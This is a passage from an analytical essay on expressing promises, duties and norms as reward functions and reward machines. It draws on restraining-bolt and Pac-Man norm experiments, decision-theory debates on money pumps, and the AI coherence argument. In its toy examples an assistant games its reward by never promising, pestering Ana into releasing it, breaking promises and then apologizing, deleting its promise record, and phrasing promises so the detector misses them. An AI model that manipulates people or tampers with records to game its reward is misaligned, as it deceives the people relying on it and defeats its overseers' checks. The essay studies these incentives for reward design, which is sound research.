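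But this reward does not express the penalty itself. Suppose a lottery is worth its average minus four times its variance. A guaranteed total of 1 is then worth 1, and a guaranteed total of 0 is worth 0. An even chance of either is worth $0.5 - 4 \times 0.25 = -0.5$, less than both. If each total had a fixed score, the average score of the even chance would lie between the scores of the two totals, so it could not rank below both. An enlarged state can therefore reproduce the best policy for a particular task without expressing the objective that made it best.

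Limits on averages cause similar trouble. Suppose an assistant should maximize the use people get from its books, but break no more than one promise a year on average. It has three plans.

| Plan | Use | Promises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 1 |
| Bold | 10 | 2 |
| Strict | 0 | 0 |

The bold plan breaks too many promises, so the cautious plan is better. Now let the assistant toss a coin between one of these plans and the strict one. Cautious-or-strict gives an average use of 2. Bold-or-strict gives 5, and it breaks one promise on average, which is within the limit. So the bold plan is worse on its own but better as half of a coin toss, and this violates independence. (Bowling and colleagues use an example of the same form.)

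A penalty of 5 for each broken promise does not quite enforce the limit. It makes the bold and strict plans both worth 0 and the cautious plan worth −1, so tossing a coin between bold and strict is one of the best policies, but so is always following the bold plan, which exceeds the limit. If the designer instead allowed at most one broken promise in any single year, the assistant would only need to count the promises it had broken that year.

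Skalse and Abate prove that when an objective combines several expected returns, a single Markovian reward can rank policies in the same way only if the combination is equivalent to a weighted sum. This holds for any MDP, including one whose states contain a record of the past. Except in trivial cases, a single Markovian reward therefore cannot express the objective of giving one reward strict priority over another, or of ranking policies by their lowest expected return.

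Switching to another formal language doesn't remove the difficulty. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective by which policy rankings each can express. Reward machines, linear temporal logic and nonlinear functions of Markovian rewards can each express a task that the other two cannot. Some very general formalisms can express everything the rest can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these general formalisms is practical to optimize.

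### What the agent could have done

Skalse and Abate call a task modal if it depends on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. Their main example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state", which an agent can obey without ever going back.

A robot might go through a door and spend the rest of the day in the next room. In one building the door opens from both sides, and in another it locks behind the robot. The robot may see and do the same things in both buildings, even though it could have returned only in the first. A reward that depends only on the history must then be the same for both days, and so must any record computed from that history. Formulas of linear temporal logic have the same limitation, since they describe only what happens along a history.

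A modal reward therefore takes the transition probabilities $\tau$ as an extra input: $R(s, a, \tau)$. Skalse and Abate prove that in any one known environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies the same way as the modal reward. But no single ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the dependence on $\tau$ makes no real difference.

This failure is weaker than the ones about averages. A designer who knows that the door locks can penalize the next room with a Markovian reward. Skalse and Abate object that the designer would have to list every state from which the agent can't get back, although the point of reinforcement learning is to let agents work in environments that nobody has mapped. They sketch an alternative, which they did not build or test, in which the agent also learns how well it could return if it tried, and the reward uses that estimate. The estimate would be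 a useful addition to the state, but a log of the agent's past actions is not a substitute for it, because the estimate concerns what the agent can do next.

### Values that cannot be compared

Completeness fails if neither of two options is better and they are not equally good. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy, which the philosopher Ruth Chang discusses as values that may not be comparable. Suppose a judge thinks neither a just sentence nor a merciful one is better. If they were equally good, a slight improvement to the just sentence, such as a clearer explanation for the victim, would make it better than the merciful one. The judge may agree that the explanation is an improvement and still not think the just sentence is now better.

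Numerical scores cannot reproduce this pattern. If neither option has the higher score, their scores are equal, and any improvement to one gives it the higher score. Recording more details of the case doesn't help, because the judge may already know all of them.

The judge may only be unsure which sentence is better, in which case completeness would still hold. Cases like this don't settle whether that is so. In 1962, Robert Aumann developed a version of expected utility theory without completeness. A designer could keep separate rewards for justice and mercy and rank one option above another only when it scores higher on both. The agent would still need some way to choose when one option scores higher on justice and the other on mercy. A promise to one person and a debt of gratitude to another may conflict in this way. Campbell Brown has found related limits on restating moral theories as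 rankings of outcomes.

### Returning a book and staying able to return it

An assistant might borrow a book from Ana and promise to return it by Friday. Whether it keeps the promise depends on the history of what happened, not on what else the assistant might have done. The record needs to include whether the promise still stands, whether Ana has the book back and whether Friday has passed. The designer can then add a penalty at the step when the deadline passes if the promise still stands and Ana doesn't have the book.

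The assistant might instead promise to stay able to return the book whenever Ana asks. Part of this promise is also a condition on histories, since a history can show that she asked for the book and did not get it. But suppose the assistant sends the book to a warehouse, where retrieving it takes a week, and Ana never asks. The assistant has broken its promise even though the history contains no refused request.

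A penalty for failed requests gives the assistant some reason to keep the book at hand, but only in proportion to the chance of a request. If there is a 1% chance that Ana will ask and the penalty is 5, the expected penalty is 0.05. An assistant that gains 0.1 by clearing its shelf will send the book away.

Directly penalizing the assistant for putting the book in the warehouse would punish a harmless act in a city where the warehouse delivers within the hour. An entry in the state for "can fetch the book today" would be right in both cities, but the assistant can't fill it in from a record of what it promised and where it put the book, because it also has to know how long the warehouse takes to deliver.

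## What happens when a promise is written as a reward machine?

A reward machine can express the assistant's promise to give Ana the book. The machine below uses the earlier figures of 10 units of use for Ana, 11 for Ben, and a penalty of 5 for breaking the promise.

| Internal state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ (no promise) | the assistant promises Ana the book | $u_1$ | 0 |
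| $u_0$ | Ana gets the book | $u_0$ | 10 |
| $u_0$ | Ben gets the book | $u_0$ | 11 |
| $u_1$ (promise in force) | Ana releases the assistant | $u_0$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ | Ana gets the book | $u_2$ | 10 |
| $u_1$ | Ben gets the book | $u_3$ | 11 − 5 = 6 |
| $u_2$ (promise kept) | anything | $u_2$ | 0 |
| $u_3$ (promise broken, repair owed) | the assistant makes it up to Ana | $u_0$ | minus the cost of the repair |
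| $u_3$ | anything else | $u_3$ | −0.5 |

No later reward depends on $u_2$, so the smallest machine would merge it with $u_0$. The losses in $u_3$ make breaking the promise worth slightly less than 6. The calculations below leave out these losses at first because they don't change any of the choices.

### Keeping promises and making them

Suppose that at step 0 the assistant can promise Ana the book or say nothing, and at step 1 it gives the book to someone. The discount factor is 0.9. Once the assistant has promised, giving the book to Ana earns 10 and giving it to Ben earns 6, so it keeps the promise.

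One step earlier, when the assistant chooses whether to promise, promising is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ and staying silent is worth $0.9 \times 11 = 9.9$. An assistant that plans ahead therefore never promises. It also never breaks a promise, so a designer who counted only broken promises would think the training had worked perfectly.

A larger penalty doesn't help, because an assistant that keeps its promises never incurs it. If the designer instead adds a bonus of 5 for keeping the promise, promising is worth $0.9 \times 15 = 13.5$, so the assistant promises in order to collect the bonus. It would promise even if Ben had hardly any use for the book and Ana was going to get it anyway.

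In general, let $B$ be the bonus and $C$ the penalty. The assistant keeps a promise if $10 + B > 11 - C$. If it would keep a promise, it makes one when $10 + B > 11$, so only the bonus affects whether it promises.

A bonus can also turn a worse option into a better one. *Promising to Do Wrong* discusses this as the puzzle of suboptimal promises. Suppose Baker can give some funds to a Classics department or to History, and that giving them to Classics is worth 8 and giving them to History is worth 10. If keeping a promise adds 5 and breaking one subtracts 5, then after Baker promises the funds to Classics, giving them to Classics is worth 13 and giving them to History is worth 5.

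The assistant can also avoid the penalty by getting Ana to release it from the promise. Suppose the machine has only the penalty, a promise is in force, and the assistant can pester Ana, which subtracts 0.5 from its reward and gets it released at once. It can then give the book to Ben for a total of $11 - 0.5 = 10.5$, which is more than the 10 it would get by keeping the promise. A larger penalty again has no effect, because there is no promise left to break.

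### Can there be a duty to promise?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we don't have to make promises, but we must keep those we make. Neither version of the machine fits this, because the assistant must not promise under the penalty and must promise under the bonus.

Cholbi (2013), in *A plethora of promises — or none at all*, makes a similar objection to utilitarianism. He thinks the best utilitarian explanation of why people should keep promises is that they give assurance, which lets others plan and worry less. But if assurance is so valuable, people will often have a duty to provide it by promising.

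In one of his examples, Matilda and Ned are perfect for each other, but their past relationships have made them wary. Both would be happier and feel more secure if they married. Marrying involves making promises, so a utilitarian has to say that each has a duty to make those promises. In another example, Cecilia is by far the best candidate for mayor, and her likely opponent is corrupt. She ought to run whether or not she promises to, but promising would reassure her supporters and strengthen her resolve, so she ought to promise too. The assistant with the bonus likewise promises what it was already going to do.

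A utilitarian might reply that Cecilia only needs to intend to run. Cholbi answers that an intention doesn't reassure anyone else. A utilitarian might also say that promises would be redundant among committed utilitarians, who would do the best thing anyway. Cholbi agrees but answers that utilitarians have to act in the world as it is. He also notes that theories that value other things besides well-being may require even more promises if they count promise-keeping as a good in itself, as the bonus of 5 does.

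Liberman thinks the problem is smaller than Cholbi suggests. Ned might rather Matilda not marry him at all than marry him out of duty, in which case a promise made out of duty would do less good. Liberman accepts that some duties to promise would remain.

Cholbi concludes that, for utilitarians, almost every promise that it would be wrong to break is also one that it would have been wrong not to make. The machine with the penalty avoids this result. Its assistant should keep the promise but should not have made it, because the penalty depends on whether the assistant promised, not on how much good the promised act does. But the assistant still isn't free to choose, because an agent that maximizes reward has a free choice only when two options are exactly equal.

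### What the repairs cost

A designer could create such a tie with a bonus of 1, which makes up for the extra unit that Ben would have got. Promising and silence are then both worth 9.9. Keeping the promise is worth 11, so there is no longer anything to gain from pestering. But the right bonus depends on what else the assistant could have done with the book. If Ben would get 30 units of use from it, the bonus has to be 20, and the assistant is then indifferent to making a promise that wastes 20 units.

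Another repair is to reward the assurance. If Ana gains $v$ from being able to count on the book, the machine can add $v$ to the reward when she accepts the promise. Promising is then worth $v + 9$, so the assistant promises when $v$ is more than 0.9. This is sensible, but it amounts to the duty to promise that Cholbi objects to, and somebody has to measure $v$. It also creates a new loophole. If $v$ is 2, the assistant can promise, pester Ana for a release and promise again, gaining 1.5 each time before discounting. To prevent this, the machine needs a separate "released" state, from which a second promise of the same book earns nothing.

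The designer could also stop the assistant from choosing whether to promise, for example by having it promise only when a fixed rule requires it. The penalty is then enough to make it keep its promises, but the designer has to decide in advance which promises are worth making.

Pestering needs a different fix. The machine could stay in $u_1$ when Ana gives a release under pressure, but this requires a detector that distinguishes a polite request from harassment. If the designer instead penalizes every request, the assistant won't ask even when Ana would gladly let Ben have the book.

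Another difficulty is that a large enough benefit can outweigh the penalty for breaking a promise. If Ben would get 16 units of use from the book, breaking the promise earns 11 and keeping it earns 10, whatever Ben wants the book for. In *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, Owens holds that an obligation makes it reasonable to ignore some opposing considerations altogether when deliberating. Riedener and Schwind adopt a similar view from Joseph Raz. A designer can imitate this with a reward machine that outputs a reward function for each internal state. While the promise is in force, the function could exclude Ben's use of the book unless he needs it in an emergency, but the designer then has to specify what counts as an emergency.

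### Restraining bolts

Researchers have built and tested machines like this for norms in general. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) defines a restraining bolt, named after the *Star Wars* device that makes droids obey, as a set of temporal-logic formulas with rewards attached. An authority adds these rewards to the agent's own. The agent and the authority observe different features of the same world, but De Giacomo and colleagues show that, under general conditions, the agent can still learn to pursue its own goal while conforming to the formulas as far as possible.

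Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, explain why it backfires to use a bolt in the obvious way, by rewarding the agent for complying with a norm. Most norms are conditional and, like the earlier formula about requests for coffee, count as satisfied whenever they require nothing of the agent. The agent can therefore earn more reward by making the task last longer.

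In their example, a merchant earns 50 for gathering wood or ore and another 100 for selling it at a market. A norm forbids taking wood, and the merchant earns $r$ for each step at which it doesn't violate the norm. The merchant starts in an area with bandits. It can fight its way out and reach the market, or it can keep making hopeless attempts to escape until its injuries end the run, at a cost of 50. Stalling lasts five steps longer and so earns $r$ five more times. With a discount factor of 0.9, the merchant leaves the wood alone only if

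$$r > 50 + 100\gamma^6 \approx 103,$$

and it prefers finishing the task to stalling only if

$$r < \frac{50\gamma^2 + 100\gamma^{10} + 50\gamma^{15}}{\gamma^{10} + \gamma^{11} + \gamma^{12} + \gamma^{13} + \gamma^{14}} \approx 60.$$

No value of $r$ satisfies both conditions.

Neufeld and colleagues therefore represent each norm with a violation specification, a formula that is true when the agent has violated the norm, and attach a penalty to that formula. For "do $\alpha$ whenever $\beta$", the formula is "at some point, $\beta$ was true and $\alpha$ was not". The idea comes from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who analysed an obligation as something that brings a sanction if neglected. An agent now gains nothing by stalling, because a step without a violation earns zero.

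The method handles a permission as an exception, adding a reward that cancels the penalty. In one test, the merchant received a penalty of 100 for taking wood, but also a reward of 100 if it had no wood yet. It took wood exactly once.

The penalty in the promise machine is also a violation specification. It avoids stalling, but it doesn't solve the problem of the silent assistant, because an agent that never promises also commits no violations.

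### Deadlines and broken promises

Promises often have deadlines, and the method covers two kinds of obligation with a deadline. An achievement obligation requires the agent to do something at least once before the deadline, such as returning a book by Friday. A maintenance obligation requires it to keep something true until the deadline, such as leaving a book on a reserved shelf until Friday. In a test with an achievement obligation, the merchant had to reach the market by sunset or lose 50, and it learned to take a shorter and less profitable route.

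Once the agent violates a norm, the violation specification stays true forever. Without a reset, the agent would either keep being punished after it stopped violating the norm or face no further penalty for continuing. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each violation. For an achievement obligation, the automaton returns to its initial state. For a maintenance obligation, it returns to the state it was in just before the violation, so every further step of the violation brings another penalty. If the assistant takes the book off the reserved shelf on Monday, it keeps losing reward until it puts the book back.

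The reset for achievement obligations doesn't suit every promise. Riedener and Schwind imagine that Norah promised to return Oscar's book by Saturday, but a friend took it on a trip and brought it back on Sunday. Norah should still give Oscar the book on Sunday. After a reset, the automaton no longer records that she owes him anything, so an agent in her position could keep the book without further penalty.

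Norah's obligation on Sunday is a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning that it arises because somebody has violated another obligation. A single formula such as "keep your promise, and if you break it, make amends" can't provide an incentive to make amends, because it becomes false as soon as the agent breaks the promise. Neufeld and colleagues give each obligation its own penalty. In their test, the merchant's penalty was 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over its goods when attacked there. When it had to cross one such area, it handed over its goods, and it then avoided a second area that it could go around. Without the reset, it would have entered the second area too, because the obligation to avoid dangerous areas would have stayed violated after the first.

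Repair works the same way in the promise machine. If the assistant never makes amends, it loses 0.5 at every step, a discounted total of 5. It will therefore apologize and replace the book at once if doing so reduces its reward by less than 5.

Refunding the penalty after an apology would be a mistake. If apologizing costs 0.2 and earns back the 5, then breaking the promise and apologizing one step later is worth

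$$6 + 0.9 \times 4.8 = 10.32.$$

This is more than the 10 for keeping the promise, so the assistant would break its promises and apologize every time.

When promises conflict, the record must also include the order in which they were made. Riedener and Schwind describe Ottoline, who promises her bicycle first to Bertrand and then to Ludwig. They think Bertrand should get it, although she may owe Ludwig the next best thing, such as her unicycle. Two copies of the promise machine would both be in the state "promise in force", which doesn't show which promise came first.

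### Norms in Pac-Man

Setting the penalties is hard. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan say that they had previously found them by trial and error, and that changing the norms meant retraining. They now treat each norm as a separate objective, so a program can compute penalties that enforce a strict order of priority. The computation needed up to 256 gigabytes of memory for two norms in a small environment.

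Even when the computation is feasible, strict priority has the drawback that an agent will avoid any action with even a small risk of violating its first priority. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose first priority is to avoid collisions. Any trip carries some risk, so the car stays in the garage. Likewise, an assistant whose first priority was never to break a promise would make no promise that it had any chance of breaking.

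They tested a looser approach in a version of the arcade game Pac-Man, with two ghosts in a small maze. The player earns 10 for each food pellet and 500 for eating them all, and loses 500 if a ghost catches it. After eating a power pellet, it can eat the ghosts for 200 each. They combined four norms in six ways:

- "Vegan" forbids eating ghosts.
- A permission allows the player to eat the blue ghost.
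- "Hungry" requires it to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100.
- "Penalty" requires it to pause for a turn after eating a ghost in violation of "vegan".

The agents were neural networks that received 83 features of the game and the current state of each norm's automaton. For each combination of norms, a search program tried 100 sets of penalties and scored the resulting agents on their points and violations. The scoring gave more weight to more important norms, but a large improvement on a less important norm could make up for a small loss on a more important one. When "vegan" was the only norm, the search chose a penalty of 1,637.

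The table shows average violations per game for PPO, one of the two learning methods. Each row is an average over 20 separately trained agents, each of which played 10,000 games.

| Norms in force | Ghosts eaten against "vegan" | "Hungry" deadline missed | Pause not taken | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.64 | 0.73 | 3.39 | 85% |
| Vegan | 0.005 | – | – | 89% |
| Hungry | – | 0.06 | – | 83% |
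| Hungry and vegan | 1.03 | 0.04 | – | 82% |
| Hungry, vegan and penalty | 1.10 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 90% |

When "hungry" and "vegan" conflicted, the agents typically ate one ghost to meet the deadline and then left the others alone. They almost never skipped the pause required after eating it. So a neural network can learn a duty that arises from a breach, at least when the duty is simple and due immediately.

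The other method, DQN, did worse on the conflict. It missed the "hungry" deadline in 41% of games and won only 18%. Agents that learned from images of the game could follow "vegan" or "hungry" alone but failed when the two conflicted. Neufeld and colleagues blame the delay, because the penalty for not eating a ghost comes only when the score reaches 100. An assistant that promised something for next month would face a much longer delay.

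The results also support the looser ranking. When "hungry", "vegan" and the permission all applied, agents with a stricter ranking missed only slightly fewer deadlines but ate the forbidden ghost far more often.

### Promises that must never fail

In the promise machine, a promise is a past event that later rewards depend on. *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for a commitment about the future. An agent in this model can take an action that comes with a condition on its later behaviour, in exchange for a reward or better prospects. If the agent doesn't meet the condition, it receives the worst possible payoff, which overrides everything it has earned.

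In their example, a robot travels between a clean laboratory and a dirty one. By entering the dirty area, it promises to visit a decontamination station before returning to the clean laboratory. It also promises to keep visiting both laboratories forever. A shorter route leads through a door with a device that might disable the robot. A robot that cared only about discounted reward would take the risk, but one that has promised to keep visiting both laboratories takes the longer route.

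In this model, a designer can reward an assistant when it makes a promise, on condition that it later keeps the promise. A reward on the history so far can't do this. A reward of 1 at step 0 makes promising Ana the book worth $1 + 9 = 10$, slightly more than silence, and the assistant can't collect that reward and then give the book to Ben.

A promise without a deadline can still leave an agent with no best plan. Suppose an agent earns 1 at each step for action *a* and nothing for action *b*, and has promised to choose *b* infinitely often. It can choose *a* for the first 50 steps and *b* from then on, which is worth about 9.95 at a discount factor of 0.9. Waiting another 50 steps is worth more. Every plan that keeps the promise is worth less than 10, and there is always a better one that puts off the first *b* for longer.

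To solve such a problem, Hahn and colleagues convert the promises into an automaton and give keeping them strict priority over reward. In a test on 10,000 random formulas, the largest automaton had 25 million states before simplification, which reduced the average to seven. The robot's route took 20 minutes to compute.

Like moral promises, these are taken on by the agent's own act, and a new one doesn't cancel the old ones. But nobody receives them, so nobody can release the agent or complain if it breaks one. They also don't allow for Ross's view that someone should break a trivial appointment to prevent an accident, or for making amends afterwards. And because the agent must keep its promises with probability 1, it can't promise anything that has even a small chance of going wrong.

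### Returning a favour

A similar machine can require a response to a favour. When somebody helps the assistant, the machine moves to a state in which a response is due. A suitable gesture moves it back, and if the assistant doesn't make one in time, it receives a penalty of 5.

This creates familiar bad incentives. Suppose a suitable gesture reduces the assistant's reward by 2, one step after the favour. A favour worth 1 to the assistant then leaves it worse off by $0.9 \times 2 - 1 = 0.8$, so it turns down small favours. If the machine gives a bonus of 3 for the gesture instead, the same favour is worth $1 + 0.9 \times (3 - 2) = 1.9$, and the assistant seeks out favours so that it can return them. Unlike a promise, a favour can also create the debt without the assistant's consent, so anyone could give an unwanted gift to get something back.

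The machine also gives the same reward whatever the motive. Liberman would rather a dinner guest say nothing about the meal than praise it only because etiquette demands it. A reward machine that receives only the label "compliment" can't distinguish sincere praise from dutiful praise. If one assistant sends flowers out of appreciation and another sends them to avoid the penalty, both earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the first over the second.

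The benefactor's motive is somewhat easier to handle, because a detector might infer from the circumstances that the benefactor only wanted to be owed a favour. The machine could then leave that help unrewarded. Judging the assistant's own motive would require a detector that could identify why the assistant acted. Even then, a reward for appreciation would give the assistant a reason to produce whatever the detector classifies as appreciation.

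### When the record is wrong

The machine's reward depends on the label "promise", which can be wrong. With the penalty of 5, an assistant that acts on the machine's record behaves as follows.

| | The record shows a promise | The record shows no promise |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant promised Ana the book | Ana gets the book | Ben gets it, with no penalty |
| The assistant promised nothing | Ana gets it, and 1 unit of use is lost | Ben gets the book |

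In both cases where the record is wrong, the assistant earns the most reward it can, so its rewards would not reveal the mistake. In their Pac-Man work, Neufeld and colleagues assume that the labels are correct and warn that a faulty detector would lead to undeserved penalties and missed violations.

Ana and the assistant could each exploit these errors. Ana could get the book by making the detector register a promise that the assistant never made. The assistant could choose words that Ana takes as a promise but the detector doesn't register. If the designer rewards the assurance she feels, such a promise is worth $v + 9.9$, compared with $v + 9$ for a plain one.

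The assistant might also be able to delete the record. If deletion reduces its reward by 0.5, the assistant can then give the book to Ben and earn 10.5 in total, the same as it would by pestering Ana. The machine ends up in $u_0$ either way, so the rewards that follow are the same whether the assistant deleted the record or Ana released it from the promise. The designer could penalize deletion, but the machine would need another label to detect it, and that label could be wrong too.

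The equivalence theorem holds only if the record is true, and a file or a detector keeps a true record only while it works properly and nobody interferes with it.

In the original restraining bolt, the authority observes its own set of features of the world, which suggests a partial remedy. If the authority also keeps the record where the assistant can't change it, the assistant gains nothing by deleting its own notes. It would still be penalized for giving the book to Ben, and would no longer know why. But it could still gain by making promises that the authority's detector fails to recognize.

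## If any behaviour can be rewarded this way, does the result say anything?

A designer could also build a reward machine that makes the assistant give Ana the book whenever she last wore a red shirt. It would need two internal states, one for red and one for any other colour, and the equivalence theorem would apply to it as it does to the promise machine. This wouldn't show that red shirts create obligations. If the method works for any behaviour, then we learn very little about promises from the fact that keeping them maximizes some Markovian reward.

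### A reward for every policy

The method does work for any deterministic policy, meaning one that picks a definite action after every history. Call the policy $\pi$ and let the reward be

$$R_\pi(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With the full history as the state, this reward depends only on the current state and action, so it is Markovian. An agent that follows $\pi$ earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10 when the discount factor is 0.9. Any policy with some chance of departing from $\pi$ earns less on average, so $\pi$ is the best policy.

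The proof assumes that the task never ends. Suppose $\pi$ ends the task at the first step, for a total reward of 1. An agent that departs from $\pi$ once and then follows it could receive $0.9 + 0.81 + \cdots = 9$. A designer can prevent this by giving a reward of $-1$ for each departure from $\pi$ and 0 otherwise.

If a policy responds only to the present state, the designer doesn't need the history to reward it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), which studies how optimizing a flawed reward can backfire, shows that any policy in an ordinary MDP is optimal for some reward, and that a deterministic policy can be the only optimal one. The first part alone would be trivial, since a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Using the full history as the state extends the result to policies that respond to the past. This removes the one restriction in the book example,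 where no reward on the present scene could put Ana ahead after a promise and Ben ahead otherwise.

The result rules out fewer behaviours as the state records more. Suppose the state records whether the assistant promised Ana the book, whether her shirt is red or blue, and the day of the week. That makes 28 situations, and a policy gives the book to Ana or Ben in each, so there are $2^{28}$ policies, about 268 million. Each is the best policy for some reward. One of them keeps every promise, one keeps promises only on Tuesdays, and one gives Ben the book exactly when the assistant has promised it to Ana. If the state records only the promise, there are four policies, and if it records nothing, there are two.

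A claim about how a reward ranks all policies, including bad ones, is more informative than a claim about only the best one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives an example with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. Those policies can be ranked in 24 orders, but Markovian rewards on the two states can produce only 12 of them. With full histories as states, rewards can produce all 24, because the policies' histories differ enough for a designer to set each policy's total reward separately. Rewards on histories still have limits. In the earlier single-loan case, none could make "lend to whoever asks" and "refuse whoever asks" the only two best policies.

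### Maurice's circle

Decision theorists faced the same difficulty when they tried to define consistent preferences. Their simplest requirement is transitivity, which forbids preferences that run in a circle. John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) gives the example of Maurice, a man who seems reasonable but breaks this rule.

| Maurice's choice | His preference | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome | Mountaineering frightens him |
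| Mountaineering or home | Mountaineering | Staying home would be cowardly |
| Home or Rome | Home | Cities bore him |

No scores for the three destinations can fit these preferences, because home would have to score higher than Rome, Rome higher than mountaineering, and mountaineering higher than home. But Maurice can reply that there are two ways of staying at home. Staying home after turning down Rome is pleasant, and staying home after turning down mountaineering is cowardly. (Turning down mountaineering for Rome is merely cultured.) With four outcomes the circle disappears:

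$$\text{home, having turned down Rome} \succ \text{Rome} \succ \text{mountaineering} \succ \text{home, having turned down mountaineering}.$$

Scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 now fit. This is the same fix as adding the promise to the state. "Home" gets two scores because it follows two different histories, just as "Ana gets the book" did.

The new description makes Maurice's preferences consistent, but he can still lose money by acting on them. Suppose he is about to go mountaineering. He pays a trader a pound to go to Rome instead, then another pound to stay home. The trader now offers him mountaineering again, which makes staying home cowardly, so he pays a third pound to go and ends up where he started, three pounds poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump, and many take it as proof that circular preferences are irrational. Broome thinks the trader cheats by turning a pleasant evening at home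 into a cowardly one, as if he had stolen Maurice's shirt and sold it back to him. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, answers that the trader has no unfair advantage, since he knows nothing that Maurice doesn't. Filipović concludes that money pumps can't justify transitivity once outcomes include what a person turned down, because traders deal in things like trips, not in trips combined with what the buyer has refused.

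### If any difference may count

Maurice's defence also works for Herb, Filipović's example of someone who is choosing between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen and wants only the highest return. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but he prefers Volkswagen to Fiat because he hates the thought of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. He can say that "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, and then his preferences no longer form a circle. The same method works for any circle of preferences, so transitivity no longer rules anything out. Critics of consequentializing, which restates a moral theory as a ranking of outcomes, call it a gimmick for a similar reason.

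Broome used this problem against a view that goes back to Hume, on which no preference is irrational in itself and rationality requires only that preferences be consistent with one another. He argued that if any difference may separate two outcomes, the consistency requirement rules nothing out. One way to avoid this is Broome's principle that two outcomes count as separate only when something about them could justify preferring one to the other. The other is to let people distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, but require them to be indifferent between some of them. Either way, some preferences are irrational in themselves, which the Humean denies. Broome allows Maurice's distinction if refusing the mountains really is cowardly, because cowardice makes staying home worse.

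Broome's principle allows a designer to distinguish a promised book from an unpromised one if a promise can make it rational to prefer giving the book to Ana. It does not allow a distinction between red-shirt days and blue-shirt days unless the shirt's colour signals something that matters.

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, defends the Humean by limiting what decision theory is responsible for. The theory starts from a description of a choice and assumes that it includes everything the agent cares about. In a textbook bet on the colour of a ball, for example, the outcomes are sums of money. If the gambler also enjoys looking at red balls, that description is incomplete. Maurice must decide which description of his choice is complete. His preferences are irrational if it is the one with three outcomes, but fine if it is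 the one with four. He can't switch between them whenever it suits him, so transitivity still has force.

Mamou thinks a separate theory should determine which descriptions are acceptable, since otherwise nobody could tell a bad decision from a bad description. He illustrates this with an experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. When the experimenters describe the same programmes by the number who will die, most people prefer the gamble. These preferences are inconsistent only if "200 will be saved" and "400 will die" describe the same outcome, and the axioms of decision theory do not settle whether they do.

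I find it hard to see how this could satisfy anyone who worried about emptiness in the first place.

This saves the formal theory but moves Broome's question to the other theory, where Mamou accepts that an argument against the Humean might succeed.

Filipović objects that Herb can meet Mamou's condition as easily as Maurice can. Herb cares whether Volkswagen is on offer, so a complete description of his choice has to mention it. When an agent's own concerns decide which differences count, nearly every circle of preferences disappears, because the agent uses the same concerns to rank outcomes and to tell them apart. James Dreier had proposed a stricter test, based on preferences that a person could never act on. Maurice, for example, must prefer staying home after turning down Rome to going mountaineering, although nobody can offer him that choice. Filipović replies that Herb could have all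 the matching preferences about shares and still reason in a circle.

The alternative is an outside standard like Broome's, but Filipović thinks such standards are hard to apply. Suppose Maurice doesn't want to stay home because he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having refused to climb one. It is hard to say whether feeling silly makes the evening worse in the relevant sense without first deciding whether it is reasonable for him to care. An outside standard also makes rationality more than a matter of consistency.

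Filipović would rather count staying home as the same outcome whichever alternative Maurice turned down, and give up transitivity as a universal rule. He still lets outcomes differ by history when the difference doesn't depend on the alternatives, as with $100 stolen and $100 received as a gift. A promised book seems to pass this test, since the promise is part of its past whatever else is on offer. But a book handed over on a red-shirt day seems to pass for the same reason, so the test doesn't exclude arbitrary distinctions.

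Mamou's rule has a further problem when the agent is a machine. Maurice can at least ask himself whether he minds being a coward. But what an artificial assistant cares about may depend entirely on what its designer rewarded, so the designer can't decide whether to reward something by asking what the assistant cares about.

### Utilities over whole histories

A similar argument arose in AI safety, where some writers reasoned that a very capable system would have consistent preferences, would therefore maximize expected utility, and would pursue its goals in dangerous ways. Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal, as *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarizes. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches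 on the ground. Its utility function could be 1 if it does whatever it in fact does, which is the reward $R_\pi$ again. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that an observer who knows only what the creature did can use a utility function that ranks that history above all others.

A money pump wouldn't expose the creature as irrational either. People pay an airline to fly them out and home again, and they don't feel cheated, because they wanted the trip. The twitching creature might likewise care about "whole delicate histories and relationships", as AI Impacts puts it.

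The replies mostly accept Shah's logic but dispute how much it matters. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between consistency and goals. AI Impacts argues that the demand for consistency still pushes systems towards goals, even if it doesn't guarantee them. Developers also train systems to achieve results, which favours systems that pursue them, but this doesn't follow from the axioms.

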